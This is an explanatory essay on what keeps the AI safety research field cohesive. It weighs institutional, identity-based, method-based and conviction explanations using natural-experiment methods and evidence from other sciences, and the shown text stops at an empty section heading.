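# Natural experiments on what holds the AI safety field together: institutions, identity or methods

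## The field, the communities around it, and three explanations of why it holds together

AI safety is a field of research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence (AI). Some of its members are philosophers who ask whether a very capable machine would seek power over people. Others are computer scientists who test language models for dangerous abilities or try to work out what happens inside them. Still others draft rules for the companies that build the models. They work at those companies, small non-profits, universities and government institutes. Many entered the field through two overlapping social movements, effective altruism and the rationalist community, and donors close to these movements fund much of the work outside the companies.

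The first organisation devoted to AI safety was founded in 2000. Since then the leading theories of what could go wrong, the favoured methods and the largest funders have all changed, yet people inside and outside still speak of one field. Jobs and grants might hold it together, or membership of the two movements, or shared tools and experiments. Another possible explanation is that its members believe the danger is real. Events that removed one of these supports, and groups that never had it, offer some evidence.

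### Where the field begins and ends

Researchers have never agreed on the field's boundary. *What Is AI Safety?*, by the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), compares three ways to draw it. The widest, the Safety Conception, defines AI safety as work that aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Work on biased algorithms, misinformation and privacy breaches then belongs to the field as fully as work on machines that might escape human control. The Catastrophic Conception restricts the field, wholly or mainly, to disasters that future systems might cause. The Engineering Conception treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, which identifies hazards in built systems and manages their risks. A project belongs to the extent that it uses safety engineering's methods, which excludes philosophical arguments about power-seeking machines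 and proposals to license large models.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the widest view, in which the common aim of reducing harm unites the field. That aim explains why an essay on power-seeking belongs with a technical paper on anomaly detection (spotting inputs that a model was not built for). They also think that a narrow boundary denies useful work priority and influence on policy. But they admit that many researchers who would accept the wide definition still treat work on bias or privacy as marginal.

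The choice of conception affects any study of what holds the field together. A researcher who switches from testing models for deception to studying algorithmic bias has left the field under the Catastrophic Conception but not under the Safety Conception. The Engineering Conception makes shared methods part of the field's definition, and the Catastrophic Conception comes close to doing the same with shared beliefs. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's working definition of a field, a "recognizably cohesive community of researchers" inquiring into a subject, also assumes the cohesion that needs explaining. A count of who stayed therefore needs a boundary set beforehand and based on what people work on, not on whom they know or what they believe.

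*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measures where the field's boundary lies in practice by mapping who writes papers with whom. The study covers 6,442 papers from the proceedings of twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, all on AI safety or on AI ethics, the neighbouring field that studies present harms such as discrimination. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-authorships were between people in the same field. Of the collaborations that involved a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher.

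That looks like a real cluster, though its boundaries are blurry. The labels come from keyword counts, and 51% of the repeat authors used the vocabulary of both camps. The sample also leaves out preprints and forum posts, where much safety research first appears. Because the co-authorship map pools six years of data, it can't show whether the same people stayed.

### Two communities and their donors

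Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, traces its growth from a small community concerned largely with malaria nets, deworming and kidney donation to a movement that steers tens of billions of dollars in grants. It now ranks existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or a comparable, permanent disaster) among its top concerns.

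The rationalist community grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings on clear reasoning and the dangers of superintelligent machines. In 2000, Yudkowsky also founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The community's main meeting place is the web forum LessWrong, where many researchers publish work on alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals compatible with human values. The rationalist and effective altruist communities share members, and in the San Francisco Bay Area and London they often share offices, houses and romantic partners. People's ties to these communities vary: some call themselves effective altruists, some only go to the conferences, and others read the forum and have friends who are more involved.

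The most prominent donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Transformer, whose primary funder is Coefficient Giving, puts the donor's spending on "navigating transformative AI" at more than $205 million since January 2024. Longview Philanthropy belongs to the same close-knit circle of donors aligned with effective altruism. So did the FTX Future Fund, which spent heavily in 2022 until the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt. These donors matter more than their size alone would suggest, because US federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research and because the donors also pay for much of newcomers' training, through programmes such as MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors.

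### A field that outlived its theories

In the 2000s the case for worry was philosophical. Yudkowsky and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom reasoned about superintelligence in the abstract. Bostrom's best-known example, from 2003, is a machine with the goal of making paperclips that pursues it at everyone's expense. As Roytburg and Miller tell the history, a 2016 paper called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* then turned the worry into an agenda for machine learning, with five problems:

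- negative side effects;
- reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted;
- scalable oversight, or how to supervise a system too capable for people to check directly;
- safe exploration;
- robustness when conditions differ from those in training.

That agenda led to newer ones, including interpretability, which studies the internal workings of models, and AI control, which looks for ways to constrain harmful behaviour. Interpretability drew a surge of newcomers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, called the interest "misguided" and attributed it to the tastes of grantmakers and of the leadership of the AI company Anthropic. Google DeepMind later pulled back from some of its own interpretability work. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) describes how critics attacked the field's closeness to effective altruism and rationalism,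 and how the field then expanded to include technical work on governance and on the safety of whole systems.

Roytburg and Miller see continuity across these changes. In their reading, side effects echo the paperclip machine, reward hacking echoes Yudkowsky's scenarios of deceptive goal-seeking, and scalable oversight restates the difficulty of supervising a superintelligence. If they are right, the underlying worry changed less than the vocabulary did, and the field's cohesion needs less explaining. But the daily work did change. Training in arguing about ideal agents doesn't by itself prepare someone to run experiments on a language model, so people had to retrain, or new people had to arrive and accept the old problem as theirs.

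### Institutions and identity

The institutional explanation is that grants, jobs, organisations and publication venues keep people in the field. The identity-based explanation is that people stay because they belong to the effective altruist or rationalist community. One study is the main source for both. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), an ethnography by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, argues that several overlapping groups have merged into a single "epistemic community", a group with its own shared values and ways of producing knowledge. A project outline from Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where several of the researchers worked, lists four sites where they watched this happen: online community-building, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

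Online community-building covers web forums and career advice. Ahmed and colleagues illustrate it with an imagined undergraduate who joins a student group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, takes a job building language models and spends her spare time on safety papers posted to those same forums. Her career, colleagues and reading then all come from one source. Forum members and moderators also decide who is accepted. Transformer reports that would-be members of the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, must first win the trust of existing members, and that the moderators do not consider a professional job in alignment sufficient.

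The other three sites plausibly work in different ways. Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive give members a shared sense of how much time is left, and a short forecast makes most other careers look like a waste of time. Research papers turn a moral concern into technical problems that people outside the community can work on. Prize competitions pay people, including outsiders, to work on questions the community has chosen. Prizes and career advice fit the institutional explanation better because they provide money or jobs, while forums and forecasts act more on belonging and belief, although none of the four fits only one explanation.

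The ethnography is hard to use for choosing between explanations because its central claim is that the practices reinforce one another. It describes well how the community keeps going, but it is a poor guide to what would happen if one part went missing. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a critique of the field, includes nearly every rival explanation in its summary of the same study, describing researchers bound by shared commitments, shared methods and overlapping funding networks.

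Hiring is a small example of how institutions and community ties overlap. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing members for a new team, told Transformer that taking on someone he already knew was "just so much easier", because he had to vet strangers. An acquaintance hired this way has both an institutional post and a community tie.

### Methods with a life of their own

The method-based explanation is that people stay because they share tools, experiments and skills that survive changes of theory. The idea comes from the philosophy of physics. In *Experiment*, a chapter of his book *Representing and Intervening*, Ian Hacking (1983) complained that philosophers of science constantly discuss theories and say almost nothing about experiment. He thought experiment has a life of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) gives his example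 of the microscope. When Ernst Abbe showed that diffraction was important to how it works, the theory of the microscope changed greatly, but people went on believing what they saw through it. They did so partly because they could inject fluid into a cell, or stain it, and watch the expected change.

The historian Peter Galison used this idea to explain how a whole science holds together. Galison (1988), in *History, Philosophy, and the Central Metaphor*, described three traditions, in theory, experiment and instruments, each partly independent and each with its own breaks. Earlier philosophers had assumed either that observation supports theory or that theory governs observation so completely that both break at once. Galison compared the three traditions to courses of brick, which a mason staggers because a wall with its joints in line would crack along them. In the same way, a physics community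 can survive a revolution in theory if its experimenters and instrument-makers carry on working through it. For example, measurements of the electron's gyromagnetic ratio, which relates its magnetism to its rotation, continued as classical electromagnetism gave way to the old quantum theory and then to the new quantum mechanics. Hacking (1990), reviewing Galison's work, added that apparatus can also change radically while theory stays the same.

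Galison's *Philosophy in the Laboratory* (1988) calls it a contingent fact about physics that the breaks do not coincide. The older hope was for one language of observation that would hold across every change of theory. Galison's later work proposes instead that for each change of theory there may be some practice that continues unbroken. The method-based explanation of AI safety therefore needs only some method to carry over at each break, and it can be a different method each time. It does not need a tool that researchers have used since 2000. This weaker claim is easier to believe but also harder to refute, since something nearly always survives.

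There are several reasons to doubt that Galison's account of physics applies to AI safety. He was explaining why an enterprise stays stable, not why particular people keep working in it. The early AI safety field had few experiments or instruments to carry over when it shifted to machine learning, so its continuity through that shift, at least, probably came from something else. Skill with language models is also just as useful for making them more capable, and that work often pays better, so a shared method could lead people out of the field as easily as keep them in it.

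Physicists also repeated the gyromagnetic measurement many times until they agreed on a value. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked for comparable checking in a pilot sample of ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its central claim. Because the sample was small and had a single coder, this is only weak evidence that alignment research has a weaker method tradition than the one Galison described.

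### Conviction, the fourth rival

The three explanations leave out the reason most safety researchers would probably give first for staying, which is that they believe the risk from AI is real and important. Omitting this conviction explanation would bias everything that follows. For example, if a researcher loses her grant and carries on unpaid, her persistence would have to count as evidence for identity or methods, when she may simply think the problem is urgent.

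Concern about AI can exist without either community. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 of a coming "dominance of the machine". Critics of the field also tend to accept that it is sincere. Transformer quotes a paper that faults research on scheming by AI systems for groupthink but describes most safety researchers as "motivated by genuine concern".

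Sincere belief can still be a product of membership. Ahmed takes roughly this view. The summary of an interview with her, Computer Says Maybe's *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, describes a community sustained by an urgency that it keeps reproducing. But people who already worry could just as easily seek out others who do. Both accounts predict that more committed members will be more worried, so a survey that found this correlation would not show which account is right. People who left the community but stayed worried, or who never joined, are more informative.

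### Three senses of cohesion

Cohesion is the degree to which a field's members stay in it, work with one another and recognise a common problem. Evidence about it comes in three forms that are easy to confuse. The first is retention, the share of a group still doing AI safety work after a stated time, regardless of employer. The second is collaboration, of the kind Roytburg and Miller measured. The third is the survival of a research programme, or whether work continues on an agenda such as interpretability, regardless of who does it.

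Any one of these can hold without the others. Paul Christiano left OpenAI, founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center and later became head of safety at a US government centre for AI standards, which counts as retention despite several changes of employer. Meanwhile METR, which began as a project inside his non-profit, became a separate organisation that tests frontier models, so the programme continued without his daily involvement. Interpretability has recruited from outside the field. The researchers Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe have described how demand for advisors drew in academics from natural language processing, and an agenda that spreads this way could outlast everyone who started it. A team can also abandon its agenda without losing anyone. A network of co-authors can stay dense despite high turnover if newcomers join as fast as others leave.

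The explanations are not equally relevant to whether people stay in the field, who works with whom, and whether a research agenda continues. A salary keeps a person in post and, if the funder is selective about the work it supports, keeps an agenda going. Friendship and forum membership are most relevant to who works with whom, and shared tools to whether an agenda continues. Conviction gives a person a reason to stay and a reason to drop an agenda that has stopped working, but no reason to write papers with anyone in particular.

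## What each explanation predicts when one support is removed

A researcher who stays in AI safety because of her salary should become more likely to leave when it stops, and one who stays because of friends in effective altruism should become more likely to leave when she falls out with them. Each explanation of the field's cohesion implies predictions like these. Some of the losses have happened. A large donor went bankrupt, organisations closed, and researchers left the communities they came from. It is hard to separate the effect of a loss from everything else that was going on at the time.

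### Natural experiments

Researchers who can't run an experiment can sometimes use a natural experiment, an event outside their control that changes one factor for some people but not for comparable others. The most famous example is John Snow's study of cholera in Victorian London. Snow thought that contaminated water spread the disease. Some of the city's water companies were upstream of its sewage outflows and others downstream, so he could compare their customers. *Capitalizing on Natural Experiments to Improve Our Understanding of Population Health* (Bor, 2016) describes how Snow began with a causal theory, spotted the natural experiment and then collected suitable data.

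Most of the difficulty is in showing that the groups are comparable. *Natural Experiments in the Social Sciences*, by the political scientist Thad Dunning (2012), places natural experiments on a continuum by how plausible it is that the event was as-if random. An event is as-if random when nothing that determined whom it hit also affects the outcome. A donor cancelling every grant because its own business has failed comes fairly close. Cancelling only the grants of its least productive researchers does not, because those researchers might have left anyway. Dunning's chapter *How plausible is as-if random?* (2012) puts this question logically before any analysis of the data, since a simple difference between two averages may mean little if the groups already differed.

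Titiunik (2020), in *Natural Experiments*, a survey of the method, objects that the phrase "as-if random" is too loose. Some people call anything haphazard random, while statisticians mean a draw with known probabilities, often equal ones. Events in the world rarely give every outcome an equal chance. Even an unexpected earthquake, for example, is more likely to destroy a hut than a concrete building. Titiunik therefore defines a natural experiment without comparing it to a lottery. Under this definition, the researcher neither designs nor carries out the assignment and does not know its probabilities, but can point to an external event that put it partly outside people's control. The researcher must still defend the separate assumption that the groups are comparable.

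One of Titiunik's examples shows how a researcher can defend a natural experiment. In the 1990s officials in Copenhagen gave four of the city's fifteen districts their own local administrations, and a scholar later used this to study turnout in a referendum. The officials had chosen the four districts by population and socioeconomic development so that together they would represent the city. A researcher can find this out and adjust for both factors. The policy also has a date, so a researcher can use earlier measurements to check whether the districts were alike to begin with. Titiunik contrasts this with an influential survey on whether money, free time and civic skills make people politically active. Nobody can say when a respondent acquired her civic skills, so there is no earlier period to check. Community ties in AI safety often pose the same problem because the slow cooling of a friendship,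 unlike a bankruptcy, has no date.

Only some of the relevant events meet this standard. A donor's insolvency can, because grantees don't control it. But a researcher who stops calling herself an effective altruist has made a choice, and her reasons (growing doubts about AI risk, say) may also affect whether she stays in the field. People who never joined the community have not lost anything, so comparing them with members is an ordinary observational study. Calling it a natural experiment would be a clear case of the "conceptual stretching" Dunning warns about, in which researchers apply the name to studies that don't credibly fit it. Such comparisons are still worth making, but they need much more evidence about how people ended up in each group.

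### Measuring the effect of a loss

Even a clean event needs a comparison group, because people leave every field all the time. The usual tool is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another. *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) calls it arguably the most popular method of its kind.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Two groups of researchers enter the field together. One group's funder later collapses, while the other group's funders survive. Shortly before the collapse, 90% of each group still does safety work. A year afterwards, retention is 70% among the grant losers and 80% in the comparison group. The grant losers' retention fell by 20 points, but it fell by 10 points among people who had lost nothing, so the estimated effect of losing the grant is:

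(70 − 90) − (80 − 90) = −10 percentage points

The comparison group stands in for what would have happened to the grant losers if their funder had survived. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) sets out the assumptions this requires. The main one is parallel trends, meaning that without the collapse, average retention in the two groups would have changed by the same amount. The groups may start at different levels. If the funder had always backed riskier people, and only 80% of them remained before the collapse, the method would still work as long as the gap would otherwise have stayed the same. But if its grantees were mostly newcomers who would have left faster anyway, the 10 points would include departures unrelated to the money. Researchers often check whether the groups moved together in earlier years, but Roth and colleagues point out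 that these checks often lack the statistical power to detect a difference.

Two further assumptions look doubtful in a field this small. The first is that the loss had no effect before it happened. If grantees heard rumours and left early, the "before" figure is already too low. The second is that one person's loss doesn't affect anyone else. People who lose grants will apply to the funders that pay the comparison group, and if they displace some of its members, retention falls there too and the estimate understates the damage.

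Differences in when people leave a community can also bias the estimate. People tend to leave one at a time, and the standard regression then uses some earlier leavers as a comparison group for later ones. Roth and colleagues show that if the effect varies between people or over time, the estimate can even have the wrong sign.

Regression discontinuity is an alternative when everyone receives a score and a known rule gives a treatment to those above a cutoff but not to those below it (Cattaneo and Titiunik 2021, *Regression Discontinuity Designs*). In 1965, for example, the 300 poorest US counties got help applying for money from Head Start, a social services programme, and researchers later compared child mortality in counties just on either side of the cutoff. If a safety funder scored its applications and paid for those above a fixed cutoff, the applicants who narrowly missed would make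 a good comparison group for those who narrowly succeeded. The main threat is that applicants may be able to control their scores precisely, perhaps with help from a friendly reviewer. The result also applies only to applicants near the cutoff, not to those so strong that any funder would have paid them.

### Predictions for five situations

The table below shows what each explanation predicts. "Leave" means that retention should fall below that of a comparable group, and "Stay" means that it should not. People who change agenda remain in the field but take up another line of research.

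| | Institutional | Identity-based | Method-based | Conviction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding lost | Leave, or change agenda to suit a new funder | Stay | Stay | Stay |
| Organisation closed | Leave, or change agenda to suit a new employer | Stay | Stay | Stay |
| Community label dropped | Stay | Leave | Stay | Stay |
| Method discredited | Stay, and change agenda if funders ask for it | Stay and change agenda | Leave | Stay and change agenda |
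| Never a member | Stay while paid | Leave | Stay | Stay |

Each row has complications. Losing one grant barely tests the institutional explanation if the researcher quickly wins another, so a study has to record who found new money and how soon. When an organisation closes, its researchers lose their pay and are separated from their colleagues. They may also lose access to computing power that their experiments need, in which case the method-based explanation would predict some departures too.

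Dropping the label alone is a small loss, because someone can stop calling herself an effective altruist and still live with effective altruists, read the forum every day and go to the same parties. The identity-based explanation predicts that she will leave the field only if those other ties loosen too. It also predicts that the field will contain few people who never belonged to the community, and that they will leave sooner than members. If they stay just as long, membership isn't necessary for staying, though it might still be what keeps the members.

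The prediction that people leave when their method fails is the hardest to define precisely. A researcher who gives up a particular interpretability technique still knows how to program and run experiments on a language model. Some practices nearly always survive, as in Galison's account of physics, so anyone testing the prediction has to specify beforehand which skills count as the method.

The conviction explanation predicts in every row that people stay. Retention is therefore consistent with it, but any single case is weak evidence for it, because another explanation nearly always predicts the same thing.

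Details of a case can help when the counts do not. Crasnow (2015), in *Natural Experiments and Pluralism in Political Science*, adapts Dunning's list of what such details show: how the event selected people, whether they underwent the change, and what happened between the change and the outcome. Suppose a researcher lost her grant and kept working because friends from the community gave her a free room for a year. A table of retention would record only that she stayed, but her story suggests that money mattered and that community ties made up for the lack of it.

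### How much ten people can show

These groups are often tiny. The following example, which is entirely invented, illustrates how much a small sample could support the argument.

Suppose ten researchers lose their funding, and eight of them still work in AI safety a year later. Each person has a 0.5 chance of staying under the institutional explanation and a 0.8 chance under every other explanation. If the ten decide independently, the probability that exactly eight stay is 45 × p⁸ × (1 − p)², where p is each person's chance of staying and 45 is the number of ways to choose eight people out of ten. This is about 0.044 when p = 0.5 and about 0.302 when p = 0.8, so the result is about 6.9 times as likely under the other explanations as under the institutional one.

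Now ten different researchers drop the community label, and again eight stay. This time the identity-based explanation predicts a 0.5 chance that each researcher stays, and the other explanations predict 0.8. By the same arithmetic, the result is about 6.9 times as likely under the other explanations as under the identity-based one.

If exactly one of the institutional, identity-based and method-based explanations is true, and all three start out equally probable, we can combine the two results by multiplying the probabilities each explanation gave them. The method-based explanation predicted both results well, while the other two each predicted one of them badly, so its probability rises from a third to about 77% and theirs fall to about 11% each.

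This is weaker support for shared methods than it looks, because neither event changed anyone's methods. The method-based explanation came out ahead only because the evidence counted against the other two. If conviction is added as a fourth explanation and all four start out equally probable, the method-based and conviction explanations tie at about 44% each, and the institutional and identity explanations get about 6% each. Data on a thousand grant losers could nearly eliminate the institutional explanation but would not break the tie, because the method-based and conviction explanations make the same predictions about grant losers.

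A failure of method is the only situation in the table that can separate the conviction-based explanation from the method-based one. Suppose a third group of ten researchers sees its method discredited, and the method-based explanation predicts that each has a 0.5 chance of staying, while the others predict 0.8. If eight stay, the probability of the conviction-based explanation rises to about 70% and that of the method-based explanation drops to about 10%. If only five stay, the method-based explanation rises to about 88%. In principle, a loss of conviction could also separate the two, since a researcher who stopped worrying about AI but continued her experiments would be evidence for the pull of methods. However, it is hard to think of an outside event that would stop some researchers worrying but not other, comparable ones.

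These figures depend on the assumed chances of 0.5 and 0.8, which none of the explanations supplies. Someone who thinks that money matters might reasonably expect 70% of people who lose a grant to stay for a year, because they have savings or are stubborn. Seeing eight out of ten stay is then only 1.3 times as likely under the other explanations. If the identity-based prediction also moves to 0.7, the three-way comparison leaves the method-based explanation at 39%, slightly above the third it started with. People therefore need to commit to numerical predictions before they see who stayed. Colleagues from one office may also decide together, in which case ten people provide less evidence than the formula assumes.

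### When two supports go at once

The collapse of FTX cost many researchers money and damaged their community. Dunning's chapter *How relevant is the intervention?* (2012) discusses such events, which "bundle" several treatments and so may not isolate the cause a researcher wants to study.

Research on income and health faces a similar problem. People who lose their jobs also lose income, and their mental health tends to suffer. According to *Estimating the causal effects of income on health*, a substantial part of that harm appears to come from losing the job itself rather than the income. A study that treated job loss as only a cut in income would therefore overestimate how much income affects mental health.

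The same mistake is easy to make about AI safety. Suppose retention falls by 40 points in a group that lost both its funding and its community ties. The loss of funding might account for all 40 points, the loss of community ties might, or each might account for 20. All of these splits fit the data equally well, because there is one measured number and two unknowns. A larger sample or a better comparison group would make the estimate of the total more precise, but it wouldn't separate the two effects. An event like this can show only the combined effect of both losses. *Strengthening tobacco control research* mentions a similar approach for tobacco laws that tend to arrive together, which is to evaluate clusters of policies instead of each policy separately.

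To tell how much of an effect comes from each support, a study needs people who lost one and kept the other. Dunning's *Introduction* quotes the biologist Stephen Jay Gould's joke that identical twins raised apart in different social classes could name their fee, since hardly anyone else would let scientists separate genes from environment. The equivalent here is an AI safety researcher who lost her grant but kept her friends in the community, or one who broke with the community but kept her salary. Even if such people can be found, those who lost grants may differ in other relevant ways from those who broke with the community. *Evaluating Interactions of Forest Conservation Policies on Avoided Deforestation* describes the same difficulty with forest policies. Governments do not place these policies at random, so land under one policy may differ from land under two in ways that affect deforestation.

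There is a deeper problem, which good data on all four combinations would not remove. The philosopher Sober (2010), in *Apportioning causal responsibility*, starts from a question that does have an answer: whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. Newton's law gives the gravitational force, Coulomb's law gives the electrical force, and the two simply add up. Supports for a career may not add up. Identity, for instance, might matter only when money is gone, as in these invented retention rates:

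| | Keeps funding | Loses funding |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps community ties | 90% | 80% |
| Loses community ties | 90% | 50% |

A researcher with a salary stays whether or not she has friends in the community. If the salary stops, friends can help her stay by offering a spare room, an introduction to another donor or a reason to hold out for a few more months. Losing community ties alone causes no drop, losing funding alone causes a drop of 10 points, and losing both causes a drop of 40. How much of the 40 is attributed to community ties, and so to identity, depends on which loss is counted first. Counting funding first attributes 10 points to funding and 30 to community ties, while counting community ties first attributes all 40 to funding. The table provides no basis for choosing between the two orders.

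An interaction like this would also mislead anyone who looked only at single losses. In the invented figures, eight in ten of those who lose only their funding stay, as do nine in ten of those who lose only their community ties. By the reasoning used for the groups of ten, these results count against both the institutional and the identity-based explanations, and in favor of methods or conviction. Yet funding and community ties together make a difference of 40 points. The effect of losing one understates its importance as long as the other remains.

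## What happened to researchers in other sciences when money, leaders or tools changed

The AI safety field is too small and too young to provide a good starting figure for predicting how many of its researchers will stay after a loss. Other sciences have better records. Economists have followed thousands of scientists whose grants arrived late, whose government stopped paying them, whose leading colleague died, or whose specialised skill suddenly became available in a games console accessory. Most of these studies count jobs or papers, so they measure retention only indirectly.

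### Late grants in American biomedicine

The cleanest evidence about money comes from late grant payments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds much of American biomedical research through a grant called the R01, which usually lasts four or five years before the lab head must apply to renew it. Even when the NIH approves a renewal, the new money can arrive late, sometimes because Congress was slow to pass the federal budget. Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, compared the staff of labs whose money came more than 30 days late with the staff of labs paid on time. They left out labs that failed to win a renewal, so every lab in the study eventually got its money. About a fifth of the renewed grants had a gap this long, and the median gap was 88 days.

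The researchers linked university payrolls to tax records to follow about 4,200 people in 600 labs that had only one R01. Among those whose funding continued, the share with no job in the United States rose from 4.2% in the year before the grant expired to 12.3% five years after. A funding gap added 3 percentage points. It added 6.1 points for graduate students and postdocs (researchers in temporary posts after a doctorate), but had close to no effect on faculty, whose universities often guarantee their jobs. The researchers detected no effect on 13,500 people in labs with several R01s, probably because the lab head could pay them from another grant.

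About half of the extra people without US jobs were missing from the 2020 census and had probably moved abroad, where some could have found research posts. But 2.6 points of the 3-point rise came from people who also published nothing in a given year, which suggests that they had given up research. This inference is weaker for technicians and administrators, who seldom publish anyway.

A funding gap immediately cut the share of staff working at US universities by about 5 percentage points, but after two years the difference had disappeared because people in the uninterrupted labs had been leaving too. Roughly 90% of the staff worked at a university when the grant expired, and only about 60% did five years later. The gap made some people leave sooner but did not increase the total who left, which a study ending after twelve months would have missed.

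The delays were not quite random. Each time a lab had to resubmit its proposal, the chance of a gap rose by 12 percentage points, so weaker labs might have been hit more often. Tham and colleagues address this concern fairly well. They show that the interrupted labs had published slightly more than the others before the delays, that employment in the two groups had moved in parallel, and that the results held after adjusting for resubmissions.

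A more serious limitation is that the money did arrive, so the 3 points measure the effect of a frightening few months rather than the permanent loss of a funder. Even so, gaps of more than 90 days did no more damage than shorter ones, so most of the harm seems to come early. One lab head told the researchers about a technician who had started another job by the time the lab's funding was secure.

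### Soviet scientists after 1991

Soviet scientists suffered a much larger loss when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. State funding for research nearly disappeared, and some scientists' salaries fell to the equivalent of $7 a month. Dezhina and Graham (2002) report that leading scientists took posts abroad and thousands of others left science.

Some Russian institutions lost a much larger share of their researchers than others. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2011) cites Russian government estimates that by 1993 the number of researchers had fallen by about 35% in higher education and 31% in industrial science, but by only 6.5% in the Academy of Sciences, which had the most prestigious posts. Prestige may have kept people there despite low pay, although some may have kept the title while earning a living elsewhere.

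Ganguli's own study examines an emergency programme from 1993, in which a foundation set up by the financier George Soros offered $500, about a year's salary, to basic scientists who had published at least three articles in approved journals since 1988. A Moscow physicist with two such articles from 1992 and one from 1988 would have qualified, while a colleague whose earliest article came out in 1987 would not. Ganguli used this rule for a regression discontinuity, since scientists on either side of the cutoff date should otherwise have been much alike.

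Half of the scientists who just missed the cutoff published at least one article between 1998 and 2002. Ganguli estimates that receiving the grant raised this share by about 40 percentage points and added 4.8 articles per scientist between 1994 and 2002, to a baseline of 3.5. The published version, Ganguli (2017), also reports that the grants more than doubled publications among scientists near the cutoff and led more scientists to stay in science.

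The 40-point figure is much less secure than it looks. Many eligible scientists never applied, and falling on the eligible side of the cutoff raised the chance of getting a grant by only 15 points. The estimate is the difference between the two sides divided by 0.15, which assumes that the extra grants caused all of that difference. An effect of 40 points therefore corresponds to a raw difference of only about 6 points, and any difference with another cause would be magnified nearly sevenfold. The estimate also applies only to scientists with thin publication records. Ganguli notes that the grant could have worked through more than money, by raising a scientist's reputation, signalling that more funding would follow, or maintaining ties to other researchers.

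The effect on staying in science was large outside Moscow and absent within it. Moscow had more alternative sources of research money and better-paid jobs outside science. Either could explain the missing effect, because a scientist with another funder would stay even without the $500, and one with a much better-paid job offer would leave even with it.

The American and Soviet estimates can't be compared directly because they measure different outcomes, but the gap between 3 points and 40 makes sense if the effect of losing a grant depends mainly on what alternatives a researcher has. One American lab head said that good people "get picked up by other labs", while a physicist at a provincial institute in the former Soviet Union in 1993 had few other labs to go to.

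### The death of a leading scientist

Leaders also hold researchers together, and a death removes one without anybody choosing it. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61 and in about 41% of cases suddenly. They identified the subfields these scientists had worked in with an algorithm that groups articles by subject and ignores who cites or works with whom. They then used difference-in-differences to compare 3,076 subfields that had lost an eminent scientist with 31,142 similar ones whose eminent scientist was still alive.

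After a star researcher died, their former co-authors published 20.7% fewer articles in the subfield than they otherwise would have, while everyone else published 8.6% more. The co-authors had been writing only about 11% of the subfield's articles, so their decline reduced its output by about 2%, while the increase from others added nearly 8%. Total output in the subfield rose by 5.2%, though that estimate is imprecise.

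Most of the growth came from people who had hardly worked in the subfield before, rather than from the star's established rivals. The newcomers worked on its central topics but drew on different literature, and other scientists cited many of their papers heavily. The line of research continued with different people, so the number of papers alone would not have shown how much the old group had shrunk.

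It is unclear what had kept the newcomers out. Few of the 452 stars can have been blocking rivals directly, since only three had recently sat on the panels that judge NIH grant applications and only three had edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a star, and they found most of the new entry in subfields that had lost an especially accomplished one. Entry also seemed weaker where the remaining researchers were close-knit. Among subfields with the more eminent stars, outsiders' output rose by about 7% where co-authors formed tight clusters and by about 14% elsewhere, although the difference was not statistically significant.

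For a study of cohesion, the main weakness of these figures is that they count articles, so a former co-author who moved to a neighbouring subject lowers the count as much as one who left science. The study also can't separate the personal loss from the financial one, because co-authors who lost a star lost a collaborator and perhaps a friend, and the NIH grants behind their work in the subfield fell by about 23%. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to sciences where collaboration works differently.

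### A cheap sensor

In November 2010 Microsoft released Kinect, a motion-sensing device for its Xbox 360 games console. Hackers soon published free software that let other machines use it. Researchers who wanted to track movement in three dimensions had previously needed to write complicated algorithms to interpret camera images. Kinect was cheap and did much of that work for them.

Furman and Teodoridis (2020), in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories*, treat this as an unexpected shock to computer science and electrical engineering. They compared researchers' publications before and after it, using software that sorts papers into topics by their content. They looked separately at researchers who had already published on motion sensing and those who had not.

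After Kinect's release, specialists in motion sensing on average published more, on a wider range of topics and further from their earlier work. Furman and Teodoridis had also considered the possibility that Kinect would make specialists redundant and that some would publish less or leave research. One specialist adapted computer-vision methods to diagnosing malaria and identifying tumours. The effects were larger among researchers new to motion sensing. One of them had worked on sound waves and began to detect seizures in infants from combined audio and video.

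Kinect made one step of the work cheaper without showing that the researchers' methods were wrong, and knowing what to do with motion data became more useful as a result. The fact that they carried on after their hard-won technique became widely available is therefore weaker evidence against the method-based explanation than it first appears. A researcher whose interpretability technique turns out to give false answers is in a worse position. New tools don't always broaden research. *The Current State of Knowledge on the Role of Research Technologies* (Barbosu and Teodoridis, 2025) reviews studies in which new tools also encouraged people to exploit a narrower set of ideas.

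### The price of changing the subject

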